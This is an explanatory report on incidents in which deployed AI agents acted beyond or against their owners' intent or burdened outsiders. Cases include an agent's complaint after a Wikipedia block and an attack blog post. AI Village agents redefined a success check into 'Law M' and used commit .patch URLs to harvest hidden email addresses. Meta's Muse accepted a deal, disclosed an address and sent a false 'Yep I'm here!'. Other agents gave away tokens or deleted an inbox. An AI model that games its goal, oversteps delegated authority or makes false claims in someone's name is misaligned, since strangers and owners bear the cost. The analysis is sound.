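A month after the matplotlib attack, an agent called Tom publicly complained about being blocked on Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, written with Claude's help in analysing the long discussion pages, gives a detailed account. Tom ran on OpenClaw and used Claude as its model. As TomWikiAssist, it edited and created articles, mostly on AI safety and forecasting, until volunteers recognised its prose as machine-written on 6 March. When they raised this, Tom said it was an AI agent.

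One editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding, and Tom fell silent. Another editor blocked the account and some days later asked on its discussion page what the agent had been for. Tom answered at length and named its supposed owner. An editor posted the string again, but it failed. According to The Wikipedian, the editor later found signs in Tom's GitHub history that the owner had changed the code between the two attempts.

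Tom then posted a conduct complaint on the discussion page. It objected to the word "clanker", a slur for robots, and said that using the string was harassment and that the questions about its owner were a personal attack. After editors blocked it from that page too, it published "The Interrogation" on its blog and wrote about the incident on Moltbook. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own articles.

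Tom's owner, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial software company. He had told Tom to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports, citing the agent's blog, that Tom made its changes without human approval. Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that Tom write about the experience.

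| | MJ Rathbun | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Fix bugs in scientific software, blog often, reply without asking | Contribute to Wikipedia articles that it found interesting |
| Trigger | A maintainer closed its pull request | Editors blocked it, questioned it and tried to disable it |
| Output | A post attacking one man's character and motives | A conduct complaint, a blog post about the questioning, a post on Moltbook |
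| Owner's part in the blog post | None, by the owner's account | May have suggested it |

Both agents had a loosely defined task, a blog and no approval step, and both complained in public when people turned them away. Tom's complaint was much milder. Tom called the block itself "fair", because it had been running an unapproved bot, and objected mainly to how the editors had treated it. It did not search an editor's past for signs of hypocrisy. A gentler personality file could explain the difference, but so could the model, the subject or Jacobs's suggestion. Neither The Wikipedian nor Gizmodo quotes Tom's personality file.

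The comparison therefore supports only part of the explanation. Broad orders and a blog can lead an agent to complain publicly when it is refused, but they do not always. The Wikipedian also describes HermeneuticMind, another suspected agent, which ignored warnings and then simply stopped. Editors had reported it on 19 March.

Jacobs's remark also shows how an owner can influence a post without leaving a public trace, since outsiders learned of his possible suggestion only because he told a reporter. MJ Rathbun's owner regularly sent messages such as "any blog updates?" If the owner sent one in the half hour after the closure, it would have been a request for a post, though hardly an order to attack anyone. The owner might then have set off the attack and still truthfully deny directing it. Shambaugh's odds don't account for that possibility separately.

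### Experiments with personality files

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that tested how agents with different personality files react when their work is rejected. They have run other tests on OpenClaw agents, but the closest evidence on this question comes from agents' ordinary behaviour on social sites.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. One had the default file, and the others had files written to make them terse, explanatory, agreeable or contrarian. The contrarian agent used about 33 phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for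 the default agent and 8 for the agreeable one. Posts and comments averaged from 9 words for the terse agent to 261 for the explanatory one.

A personality file can clearly change how an agent argues, but the size of the effect is less certain. Only one agent used each file, and every scheduled prompt included the instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which would strengthen the file's influence. The measure also counts a polite "but" the same as an insult. In a separate comparison, agents with the default file and four other models used between 14 and 20 of the phrases it counts per 100 sentences, so the model probably matters too, though those agents also received a different prompt.

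Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit SOUL.md, and they cite MJ Rathbun as a documented case of personality drift. Shambaugh's evidence does not establish that drift occurred.

A smaller test found less influence. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 30 hours on a simulated island without a SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. It found no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. The two results are compatible, since the file may have a large effect on an agent's manner but little effect on what it does. If the same holds for MJ Rathbun, the owner's orders would explain why it blogged about the rejection, and the file would help explain why the post was so hostile.

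Agents on Moltbook rarely react to criticism. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged – or Just Reply?* (2026) found that after someone challenged a post on Moltbook, its author returned to the thread in 0.9 to 1.6% of cases, depending on the community, compared with 32.0 to 51.4% on Reddit, a discussion site for people. An exploratory analysis also found no measurable change in how challenged agents wrote afterwards. The study was observational, and a challenge in a forum is milder than a rejected contribution. But an agent that never returns to a dispute has no chance to escalate it, so the owner's order to keep checking for mentions looks more important.

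## Unsolicited email and floods of messages

MJ Rathbun and Tom wrote about people they had already clashed with, but other agents have written to strangers, usually politely. Some do so because their owner has set a broad goal, such as helping people or finding projects to work on. Contacting strangers then looks like progress, and the agent has no instructions to consider their time. In other cases, the owner sets no such goal but connects the agent to a messaging app, and a fault or an overlooked setting makes it write to people the owner never meant it to contact.

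The messages often show whether an agent was pursuing a goal or a bad connection was at fault. An agent with a goal picks its recipients for a reason and writes something suited to each one. Messages caused by a bad connection go to whoever is in the owner's conversations and may serve no purpose.

### AI Village's acts of kindness

The most complete record of email sent by agents pursuing a goal comes from AI Village, a public experiment by the American nonprofit Sage, which publishes the logs. The agents are built on models from several companies. Each has a computer and a Google account, and they work for some hours a day towards a goal that Sage's staff choose. Because no private individual runs them, the case is a comparison rather than an example of a personal agent acting against its owner.

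On 22 December 2025, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. In his message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he also said he wanted the acts to be "wonderful" and to benefit a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

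The agents soon replaced that condition with one they could meet without anyone else. Their new procedure, which they called "Law M", was to check that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the email was in the Sent folder. These checks could confirm that an email was sent, but not that the recipient welcomed it. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of a thank-you note to The Carpentries, an educational nonprofit, although a reply was the only evidence that could have made the note count.

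On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 emails and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. On the second, Opus sent 12, Haiku sent 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent 14 to craft bloggers. The tally reached 118 acts on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. These figures come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, and it is unclear whether the tally covers every agent. At least one time in the summary looks wrong. It dates a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, to 18:10 on Christmas Day, 18 minutes before the log shows Opus writing to him.

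Opus had found a way to get email addresses that people had chosen to keep off their GitHub profiles. Each saved change to a project, called a commit, records its author's name and email address. Anyone who adds ".patch" to a commit's URL on GitHub can get a plain-text version that includes the email address.

This was how Opus reached Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding standard. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from raw logs extracted from the project's website. Opus reported finding Pike's address at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day. It typed the subject line and the body in separate sessions and sent the email at 18:43. It had written to two other programming language designers in the previous half hour, about 15 minutes apart, and after emailing Pike it immediately started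 looking for a fourth recipient.

The email thanked Pike for more than four decades of work and praised the simplicity of his designs. Its facts appear to be right, except perhaps the date. It began "On this Christmas Day", but Pike's inbox showed that it arrived at 5:43 in the morning, which fits the time in eastern Australia, where it was already 26 December. Pike wrote that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. He objected to being thanked for simpler software by an industry he accused of wasting trillions on equipment.

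Emails from an earlier AI Village project contained far more mistakes, but many probably reached nobody because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison quotes a November post in which the project reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information. The .patch technique later let Opus write to real people, some of whom complained.

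The summary lists only one confirmed warm reply, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business. If all 157 acts were emails, 0.6% of them succeeded. The agents' goal did not penalize unwanted emails, and each new email was another chance of a thank-you, so even an agent that applied the confirmation rule honestly would have kept sending them. If Binksmith had told the agents to subtract a hundredth of an act for every email that nobody welcomed, their score would have been 1 − 1.56, or −0.56, and they would have done better to send nothing.

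Dan Abramov, one of the recipients, asked the agents to tell the whole village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". Binksmith banned unsolicited email, and the agents stopped sending it. But they still had a goal that involved doing things for strangers, so they began preparing contributions to open-source projects. According to the summary, Binksmith had to ban pull requests and GitHub comments 37 minutes later.

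The emails were consistent with the instructions, and Sage disowned them afterwards. Willison argued that the project had drawn the wrong lesson from the November emails by focusing on their errors. He thought the real problem was that agents could write to strangers without human review. He also noticed that some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because the emails were signed with the name of its model. He first thought that Sage should have cut off the agents' email accounts, but realised that an agent with a web browser could register a new one.

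### Emails to academics

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender said it was Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent, and wrote that his work on AI minds addressed "questions I actually face". Nobody could tell at that point whether an agent had decided to write the email. Futurism's *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* pointed out that a person could have told an agent to write it.

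About a month later, Alexander Yue, a physics and computer science student at Stanford, came forward as the owner. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, he had written the agent in 306 lines of code to see what a model would do with memory, web access and limited credit. Infobae's *¿Estudias la conciencia en la IA?* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, adds that he gave it an email service and a credit card. He told it that it was fully autonomous and had to decide for itself what it wanted to do.

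*Aris* (2026), a copy of the public repository of Yue's agent, helps to explain how the agent came to write to a philosopher, though that instruction does not mention philosophers. The agent, which named itself after Aristotle, first ran on 25 February and then ran every four or five hours. It worked through eight theories of consciousness and personal identity. It also built a tool for reading email and tried to open accounts on LinkedIn and Substack, but ran into CAPTCHAs, tests meant to keep out bots. On 27 February it noted that its reading was complete and that it was "Shifting to writing and engagement". It had $61.39 left of its original $100. Its last two sessions had cost about $5.80 each, so it could afford roughly ten more.

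With the money running out, the agent emailed three people whose work it had read: a researcher at Anthropic, another at Google DeepMind, and Shevlin. Yue told Fast Company that the agent seemed to conclude that each of its few sessions had to be meaningful. Only Shevlin answered, and the agent could not read his reply. This may have been due to an error, since the agent had read at least one email from Yue.

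Yue did not ask for these emails, but they were not against his intent. He had given the agent the means to send them and told it to choose its own activities, and neither report suggests that he objected to its choice.

Yue suspects that his own wording steered the agent towards philosophy. He thinks that addressing the model as "you" and calling it autonomous drew on what it had learned from people writing about autonomy. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, attributed the behaviour more to the model. In the exchange that Futurism reports, he argued that Claude has in effect been told to act as an assistant that is humble, curious and unsure whether it is conscious, and that it could just as well adopt a very different persona. Cameron Berg, who studies whether AI could be conscious and has received quite a few such emails, acknowledges that the agents sending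 them usually run on Anthropic's models. That fits Birch's explanation, but the people who build such agents may simply prefer those models. Yue's instruction and Claude's training could both have contributed.

Other emails of this kind are harder to assess because no owner has explained them, and without the instructions behind them, nobody can say whether the owners wanted them. One of Berg's came from "Isabella Cognita", which claimed to run on Claude Opus 5. In the English wording in Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*, it offered him "first-person access" to the questions he studied. Berg is not sure that an AI wrote it, and a mischievous human could have. In the summer of 2026, another agent asked the philosopher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence, and he worried that it was a scam. In September, Horgan complained in *Ass-Kissing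 AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026) about an email from an agent called Wren.

Some appeals for money come from a platform's design. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents on a platform called iLands sent to the news site Futurism in six weeks. One agent, Yun, wrote that it ran on a budget that shrank with every action and had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20. iLands calls itself a "user-generated agent network", so private users may have created some of these agents. But a budget like Yun's gives an agent a reason to ask strangers for money, and the emails look like the product working as designed.

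Yun also wrote that it had avoided contacting one publication because the publication had a policy against AI-written submissions. If that is true, a published policy can deter some agents, though matplotlib's did not deter MJ Rathbun.

### Approaches to maintainers

Coding agents have also offered their services to people who run open-source projects. In February 2026, one calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains PouchDB, a database for JavaScript programs. It said it was an autonomous AI agent, claimed that OpenClaw had accepted at least six of its pull requests, and asked whether it could work on PouchDB or his other projects.

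Lawson also works for Socket, which sells security tools to developers and looked into the account. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the account's GitHub profile dates from 1 February. Within days the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects, and 22 projects had accepted changes from it. The profile did not identify it as an AI, so maintainers who had not received the email had no easy way to know.

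Kai Gritun's owner probably wanted the outreach. The agent advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw, and a record of accepted work at well-known projects would help to sell it. Socket calls this "reputation farming" and warns that an attacker could use the same method to win maintainers' trust before slipping in harmful code. Socket found nothing malicious in the agent's changes and acknowledged that they had improved the projects. Nobody has published the agent's instructions, so its owner might have asked only for good code, and the model might have added the self-promotion itself. But there is no evidence of that, so the case does not belong among those in which an agent defied its owner.

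The owner of "Elif", an agent that emailed a sales pitch to Julien Danjou of the software company Mergify, presumably also wanted it to send such emails, since it was seeking customers for a tool that sorts good pull requests from bad ones. Danjou reports in *An AI Agent Emailed Me* that when he asked how many customers it had, it replied that it had none and that it was an AI agent, and named the researcher who ran it.

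An owner can be satisfied with an agent that burdens other people, since each owner may see only the few messages their own agent sends. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that poor AI-generated submissions mostly reach the largest projects, which have more people to deal with them, and that maintainers of smaller projects fear they will be next.

Some agents also send more messages when they get no response. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the developer spf13 describes setting the coding agent Jules to work on two of his own projects and then going on a cruise. Because he had not accepted its first pull requests, Jules opened more every day, and he came home to over 120. Only he received them, so this was not a public action. But a volunteer who receives such requests from someone else's agent may also be on holiday, and cannot switch the agent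 off.

### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and, according to news coverage, also messaged random contacts. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) first reported the story on 4 February, and The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) carries it at length.

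The report does not give a technical cause, the number of contacts who received messages, the content of the messages or how long the flood lasted. Boyd does not appear to have published logs, which leaves only the owner's account to a journalist. The software's documentation can at least narrow down the possible causes.

An iMessage connection lets an agent do far more than a daily digest requires. Anthropic's *iMessage* describes a similar connection for the company's programming agent. The connection reads the Mac's message database directly and sends replies through Apple's scripting system. OpenClaw's set-up instructions point the program to the same kind of database. If the Mac is signed in to the owner's account, the agent can see the owner's conversations, and its messages arrive under the owner's name. OpenClaw also describes a set-up in which the agent has its own user account on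 the Mac and a separate iMessage identity.

OpenClaw's default setting on iMessage, WhatsApp and several other services was "pairing", according to a project page from when the program was called Clawdbot. When an unknown person wrote in, the software replied with a short code and withheld the message from the model until the owner approved the sender. If Boyd used his own iMessage account, a friend who texted him could have received an unexplained eight-character code in reply. This could account for some of the messages to random contacts, without the model having decided to send them.

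These codes cannot easily account for the other 500 messages. According to Clawdbot's documentation from late January, the software issues about one code per hour to each sender and allows three pending requests per service, each expiring after an hour. At three codes an hour, sending 500 would take about a week, and only if people kept writing to Boyd around the clock. His wife alone could have received no more than about 24 a day.

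A loop would better explain the number of messages. Suppose the agent sends Boyd a message from his own account, and the message goes into the database. If the software fails to recognise the message as the agent's own, it passes the text to the model as a new message from Boyd. The model's answer goes into the database too, and the cycle repeats. At one round every ten seconds, the count would pass 500 in less than an hour and a half. The same fault in Boyd's conversation with his wife would flood her phone too. Each reply might be sensible by itself. This is conjecture, and Boyd may also have changed a setting or given an instruction that he did not mention.

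Nothing in the report shows that the model chose to bother people, although headlines describing the agent as having gone "rogue" suggest it did. The messages, which should all have been in the database on Boyd's Mac, would probably show whether this is true. Eight-character codes would point to pairing, hundreds of replies a few seconds apart would suggest a loop, and messages composed for particular friends would mean that the model had a larger part.

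Whatever the cause, Boyd needed the agent to write to only one person. Anthropic's connection can limit an agent to a list of approved contacts, or to the owner's conversation with themselves. Such a limit works even when the model misunderstands its task, as long as the software enforces it on both outgoing and incoming messages.

### Mistaken for a son

Loni and Clinton Stark, who run a website and build AI agents together, had a similar problem when they connected an OpenClaw agent named Molty to WhatsApp. It answered messages from Clinton's parents, who thought for a while that they were talking to their son. Stark (2026), in *Our AI Agent Accidentally Talked to the In-Laws for an Hour*, recalls that his father will chat with anyone, so the conversation continued until something felt wrong. The conversation and the couple's own testing used up $20 of credit in a couple of hours.

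Unlike Boyd's agent, Molty seems to have answered only people who wrote first. But it did not make clear that it was an AI, whereas the email to Pike ended with a notice that he was dealing with one. The parents may have told Molty things they meant only for their son.

Stark blames a default setting that let the agent talk to everyone in their contacts. But according to the project's documentation, the default for WhatsApp was also pairing, so the agent should have sent Clinton's parents a code instead of talking to them. The couple may have chosen a more open setting during installation without realising what it did, or approved the parents by mistake. Their version may also have behaved differently from the documentation. Stark does not give the configuration, which would show whether the software or the couple gave the parents access.

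Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines. The Starks could have been such users, but Clinton's parents had no guidelines to read.

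## Deals, profiles and payments made in the owner's name

Molty chatted with Clinton Stark's parents but does not seem to have promised them anything. Other agents have agreed to sales, opened accounts and given away property in their owners' names. Usually the owner had given the agent a task, such as making a sale or investing a sum, and the agent made a mistake on a point the owner had never mentioned.

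Short orders leave many such points open. Suppose Marta, the gardener in the earlier example, tells her agent to sell her old lawnmower for €80. A stranger writes, "Would you take 60 if I pick it up tonight?" To answer, the agent needs to know her lowest price, her address and whether she will be at home. Marta never named a lowest price, but her address is in her emails. Her calendar is blank for the evening, which could mean that she is free or that she doesn't write down her evening plans. The agent could ask her, but its model was trained to give helpful, complete answers, and it seems to have enough information to give one. It replies, "Sure, come by after seven," and adds the address.

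In that reply, the agent guesses about both the facts and its own authority. It assumes that Marta will be at home, and it may be right. It also assumes that it may accept €60 and tell a stranger where she lives. It can't learn from her files whether she would allow either unless she wrote that down, even if it finds her address there.

The stranger sees none of this guesswork. The message comes from Marta's account, so he takes it as her word and sets off. Under the doctrine of apparent authority in English and American law, a promise can bind a person who never approved it if they let someone appear to speak for them and an outsider reasonably relied on that appearance. It is less certain how courts would apply the doctrine to software.

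His question also prompted the agent to guess, since it would otherwise have had no reason to decide on a lower price that evening. An order such as "explore what you can do" leaves an agent even more to guess. A website's registration form can also prompt guesses, because an agent has to fill in the name, photograph and description fields to finish signing up.

Delegation can be much narrower than this. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced new AI features for Facebook Marketplace, where people in the United States and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* (2026) describes a feature that replies automatically when a buyer asks whether an item is still available. Sellers can read and edit the replies while they create the listing. A reply may be wrong if the item has already sold, but the seller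 knows in advance which question the software will answer and what it will say.

### Matt Robb's keyboard

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, gave Meta's agent Muse much more freedom. In late September 2026 he let it handle his Marketplace listings for a day, including one for a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard. He went into it "like a guinea pig", he said in an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times carried.

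Muse is a finished consumer product. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it looks like a text-message thread and runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Users can name their agent and choose how it communicates. Most owners of OpenClaw agents are tinkerers, but Robb had no server to configure and no AGENTS.md to edit. He set the limits of Muse's access mainly by answering its requests for permission. The full records of what it did were on Meta's machines.

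NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the screenshots Robb posted. Messages from his account gave a buyer the pickup location for the keyboard. The buyer replied that he would try to come that night and would write before setting off, and later confirmed that he would arrive between 8 and 10 pm. By Muse's account, he reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

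Robb complained that Muse had agreed to a "lowball price". NDTV Profit reports that he had listed the keyboard for CA$15, but that is so low for this keyboard model that it may instead be the price Muse accepted.

Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name. It did not explain to Robb what had happened until afterwards, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Robb posted about the incident on 27 September.

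Robb and Meta at first seemed to contradict each other. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, quotes David Singleton of the Muse team, who wrote that investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

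Both statements could be true, because Muse had asked for permission much earlier and about something else. When Robb went through the records with Meta's team, he learned that he had given standing permission during set-up. SMARTmania reports that Muse had asked to send messages to Marketplace buyers, with the option to allow this once or always, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

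Robb had agreed to the sending of messages. But a message can accept a price, disclose an address or make an appointment, and he believed that he would decide on those things case by case. Muse acted without a fresh answer from him at five points:

| What Muse did | What it had from Robb | What the act took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | A listing to handle and permission to message buyers | That handling a listing includes settling the price |
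| Gave out the address | A template with the address in it | That any buyer who agreed to a pickup could have it |
| Agreed to a pickup that night | The same standing permission | That Robb would be at home and willing to meet a stranger |
| Replied "Yep I'm here!" | The same standing permission | That he was in the building |
| Apologised to the buyer | The same standing permission | That he wanted to apologise, and in those words |

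The right-hand column describes the conditions under which each act would have been acceptable. It does not record Muse's reasoning. NDTV Profit points out that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account explains why the agent made these decisions.

Robb's complaint is weakest on the address, because he had entered it for pickups, and a seller who offers pickup eventually has to tell the buyer where to go. His complaint about the price and the appointment is stronger, since permission to send messages does not obviously include permission to make a deal.

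The reply at 9:27 was a different kind of failure, because Robb's permission could not have made it true. Muse called it "my auto-reply" and suggested that such replies should stop claiming he was at home when it could not verify this. The software may therefore have sent a stock phrase without checking anything. In a chat, "I'm here" often means only that someone is reading the messages, but to a man standing at the entrance, it meant that somebody was about to come down with a keyboard. The stock phrase is conjecture, but it would explain how an agent could write something so plainly false without trying to deceive.

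The evidence for this case is better than for most. Robb's screenshots count as an owner's account with artefacts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI misbehaviour based on transcripts that users post online, treats the public share links that some chatbots offer as more reliable than screenshots, because nobody can doctor them. Screenshots, however, can capture an agent's actions outside a chatbot conversation. Robb could have altered his, but Meta had its own records and does not appear to have disputed the deal, the disclosure or the false reply.

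Meta's records corrected the story in one respect. Early reports, such as TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, stated that Muse had given out the address without permission, and Robb believed this too when he wrote his first post. He had forgotten or misunderstood a button he had pressed himself. He tests technology for a living, and people who don't are at least as likely to make the same mistake. If Muse had run on his own computer, with nobody else to go through the logs with him, the error might never have been corrected. Singleton's mention of "similar reports" suggests that other users had complained about Muse before Robb did, and some of those disputes may have had the same cause.

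### Dating profiles and a stranger's photographs

In February 2026, some OpenClaw agents reportedly created dating profiles that their owners had not asked for. *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes agents that set up profiles and interacted with other people on their owners' behalf, sometimes without the owners' knowledge or consent. In at least one case, a fake profile also used photographs of a real person without that person's permission.

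An unrequested profile at first concerns only the owner and the agent. The entry does not include the owner's instructions, so the agent may have gone beyond its task, or it may have joined a dating site under a broad order to try things out, which the owner later regretted. Once the profile is online, it also affects other people. Someone who writes to it may spend an evening getting to know a person who is unaware of the conversation.

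The owner's wishes matter much less for the photographs. Even an owner who had asked for the profile in writing and approved every word could not have consented on behalf of the person pictured. That person had no agent, had done nothing to create the profile and could not change any settings. They might never learn of the profile, and if they did, they would have to persuade the site or an owner they didn't know to remove it. Whether the agent acted against its owner's intent is therefore only part of the problem.

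A human could also have chosen the photographs. People made fake dating profiles with stolen pictures long before agents existed, and the entry does not make clear whether the agent found these pictures itself or received them from its owner. If the owner supplied them, the agent was following instructions rather than acting on its own.

All this evidence is second-hand. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated, and the text treats OpenClaw as a single assistant, although each agent had its own owner, model and files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also warn that incident databases such as the OECD's rely heavily on news reports, which favour novel and emotive stories. A story about a program looking for a partner without telling anyone fits that description. The entry supports the claim that such profiles existed, but gives no count of them.

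### Lobstar Wilde's donation

A few weeks after OpenClaw became popular, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger several hundred times the amount he had asked for. Its owner was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had led AI work at Cline, a startup that makes a coding agent. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, on 20 February 2026 Pash gave the agent its own account on X and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Its task was to turn the money into $1 million.

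Strangers then created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly because of a joke or a trend. They named it LOBSTAR after the agent and arranged for the fees to go to the agent's wallet. COIN360 reports that members of the token's community also sent the agent about 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, and that the agent chatted with people on X and occasionally gave them small tips.

Within three days of the launch, a user called "treasure David" told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus "due to a lobster like you" and that he needed 4 SOL for treatment, and gave his wallet address. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* values 4 SOL at about $300. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its entire holding of the token.

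Pash had asked for trading profits, and a donation brings the agent no closer to $1 million, so the agent had to infer that it could give money away. Its earlier tips make that inference less surprising, and Pash may well have enjoyed them, since the agent's public antics were part of the experiment. The stranger's message included the reason, amount and address needed for a payment. The agent could not check whether the uncle existed, and the story about the lobster reads like a joke. Still, if it had sent 4 SOL, the mistake would have cost 0.6% of the original $50,000.

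Two explanations have circulated for the size of the gift. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) relays Pash's own analysis, and DEXTools gives a similar version. The agent's session crashed and restarted, and the agent lost the earlier conversation, including any record of the tokens it had received from the community. When it next checked its wallet, it treated the whole balance as tokens it had just bought and sent them all, as if making a small donation. DEXTools adds that nobody had hacked the agent.

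The other explanation is a decimal error. According to analyses cited by BlockEden.xyz, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 1,000 times as many.

Pash's explanation fits the transfer better, because an agent that mistook its whole balance for a recent purchase would send everything it had, as this one did. A slip of three decimal places would produce that result only if the balance happened to be 1,000 times the intended gift, or if the software reduced an impossible payment to whatever was available. The identical digits in 52,439 and 52.439 million also suggest that someone calculated the smaller number from the larger one afterwards. The blockchain confirms the amount sent, but only the session's transcript could show what figure the agent had in its input.

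If Pash is right, the agent's assumed authority and lost memory both contributed to the result. The agent would not have considered a payment if it had kept to trading, and it would have given away about $300 if it had not lost its memory.

The loss is hard to value in dollars. ForkLog and DEXTools value the tokens at about $250,000, or roughly 0.5 cents each. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000, or about 0.8 cents each. The price was moving quickly, so both figures may be right for different times. Selling the tokens might not have raised either sum, because a memecoin has few buyers and a large sale pushes its price down. According to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The publicity then attracted traders and the price rose, by 32% according to Whale Alert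 and by 190% according to BlockEden.xyz.

### Who bore the cost and what could be undone

| Case | Delegated | Inferred | Who bore the cost | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb's keyboard | Marketplace listings for a day | Authority to accept a price and arrange a pickup; that Robb was in | The buyer, who made a wasted trip; Robb, who got a bad rating | The sale, until the buyer set off; not the disclosure of the address |
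| Unrequested dating profiles | Not reported | That the owner wanted a profile | The owner and anyone who wrote to the profile | The profile, by deletion |
| A stranger's photographs | Not reported | If the agent chose them, that it could use them | The person in the photographs | The profile, but not copies that others had saved |
| Lobstar Wilde | $50,000 to trade | Authority to make gifts; that the whole balance was a small purchase | The agent's wallet | Nothing, unless the recipient chose to return the tokens |

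Outsiders bore many of the consequences, though they had delegated nothing and some did not know an agent was involved. The keyboard's buyer could not reliably tell from the chat which messages came from software. TechRadar reports that he drove half an hour to the building, and with the wait and the return journey he lost nearly an hour and a half. He and Robb later settled the matter, and SMARTmania reports that he came back and bought something else. Robb, whose building has security, pointed out that the evening could have gone much worse if the stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

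Lobstar Wilde is the exception, because the outsider gained from the agent's mistake. The tokens the agent gave away had also come from other people, so Pash's agent lost a windfall rather than money he had put in.

The time available to correct a mistake also varied. Muse's promise to sell did little harm until the buyer relied on it. The two had agreed on a time in advance, so one message to Robb before the buyer arrived might have been enough to call off the meeting or get Robb to the door with the keyboard. An address, however, can't be taken back once someone has read it. Payments in cryptocurrency are just as final, a risk that the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) highlights. A bank or card company can sometimes reverse a payment made in error, but no equivalent institution can reverse one on a blockchain.

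Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys the owner hands over. The owner's instructions also matter. Robb made his more precise after the failed pickup by telling Muse never to agree to another without checking with him. But he had already set a minimum price for a different item, and Muse seems to have suggested that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error.

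## Limits the owner had set that did not hold

Matt Robb did not tell Muse to check with him about pickups until after a stranger had waited outside his building. Other owners had set a limit in advance, or thought they had, and their agents crossed it. Some of these limits were instructions that may no longer have been in the model's input when it acted. Others were working controls that covered less than the owner assumed.

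### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan first.

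Yue says that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

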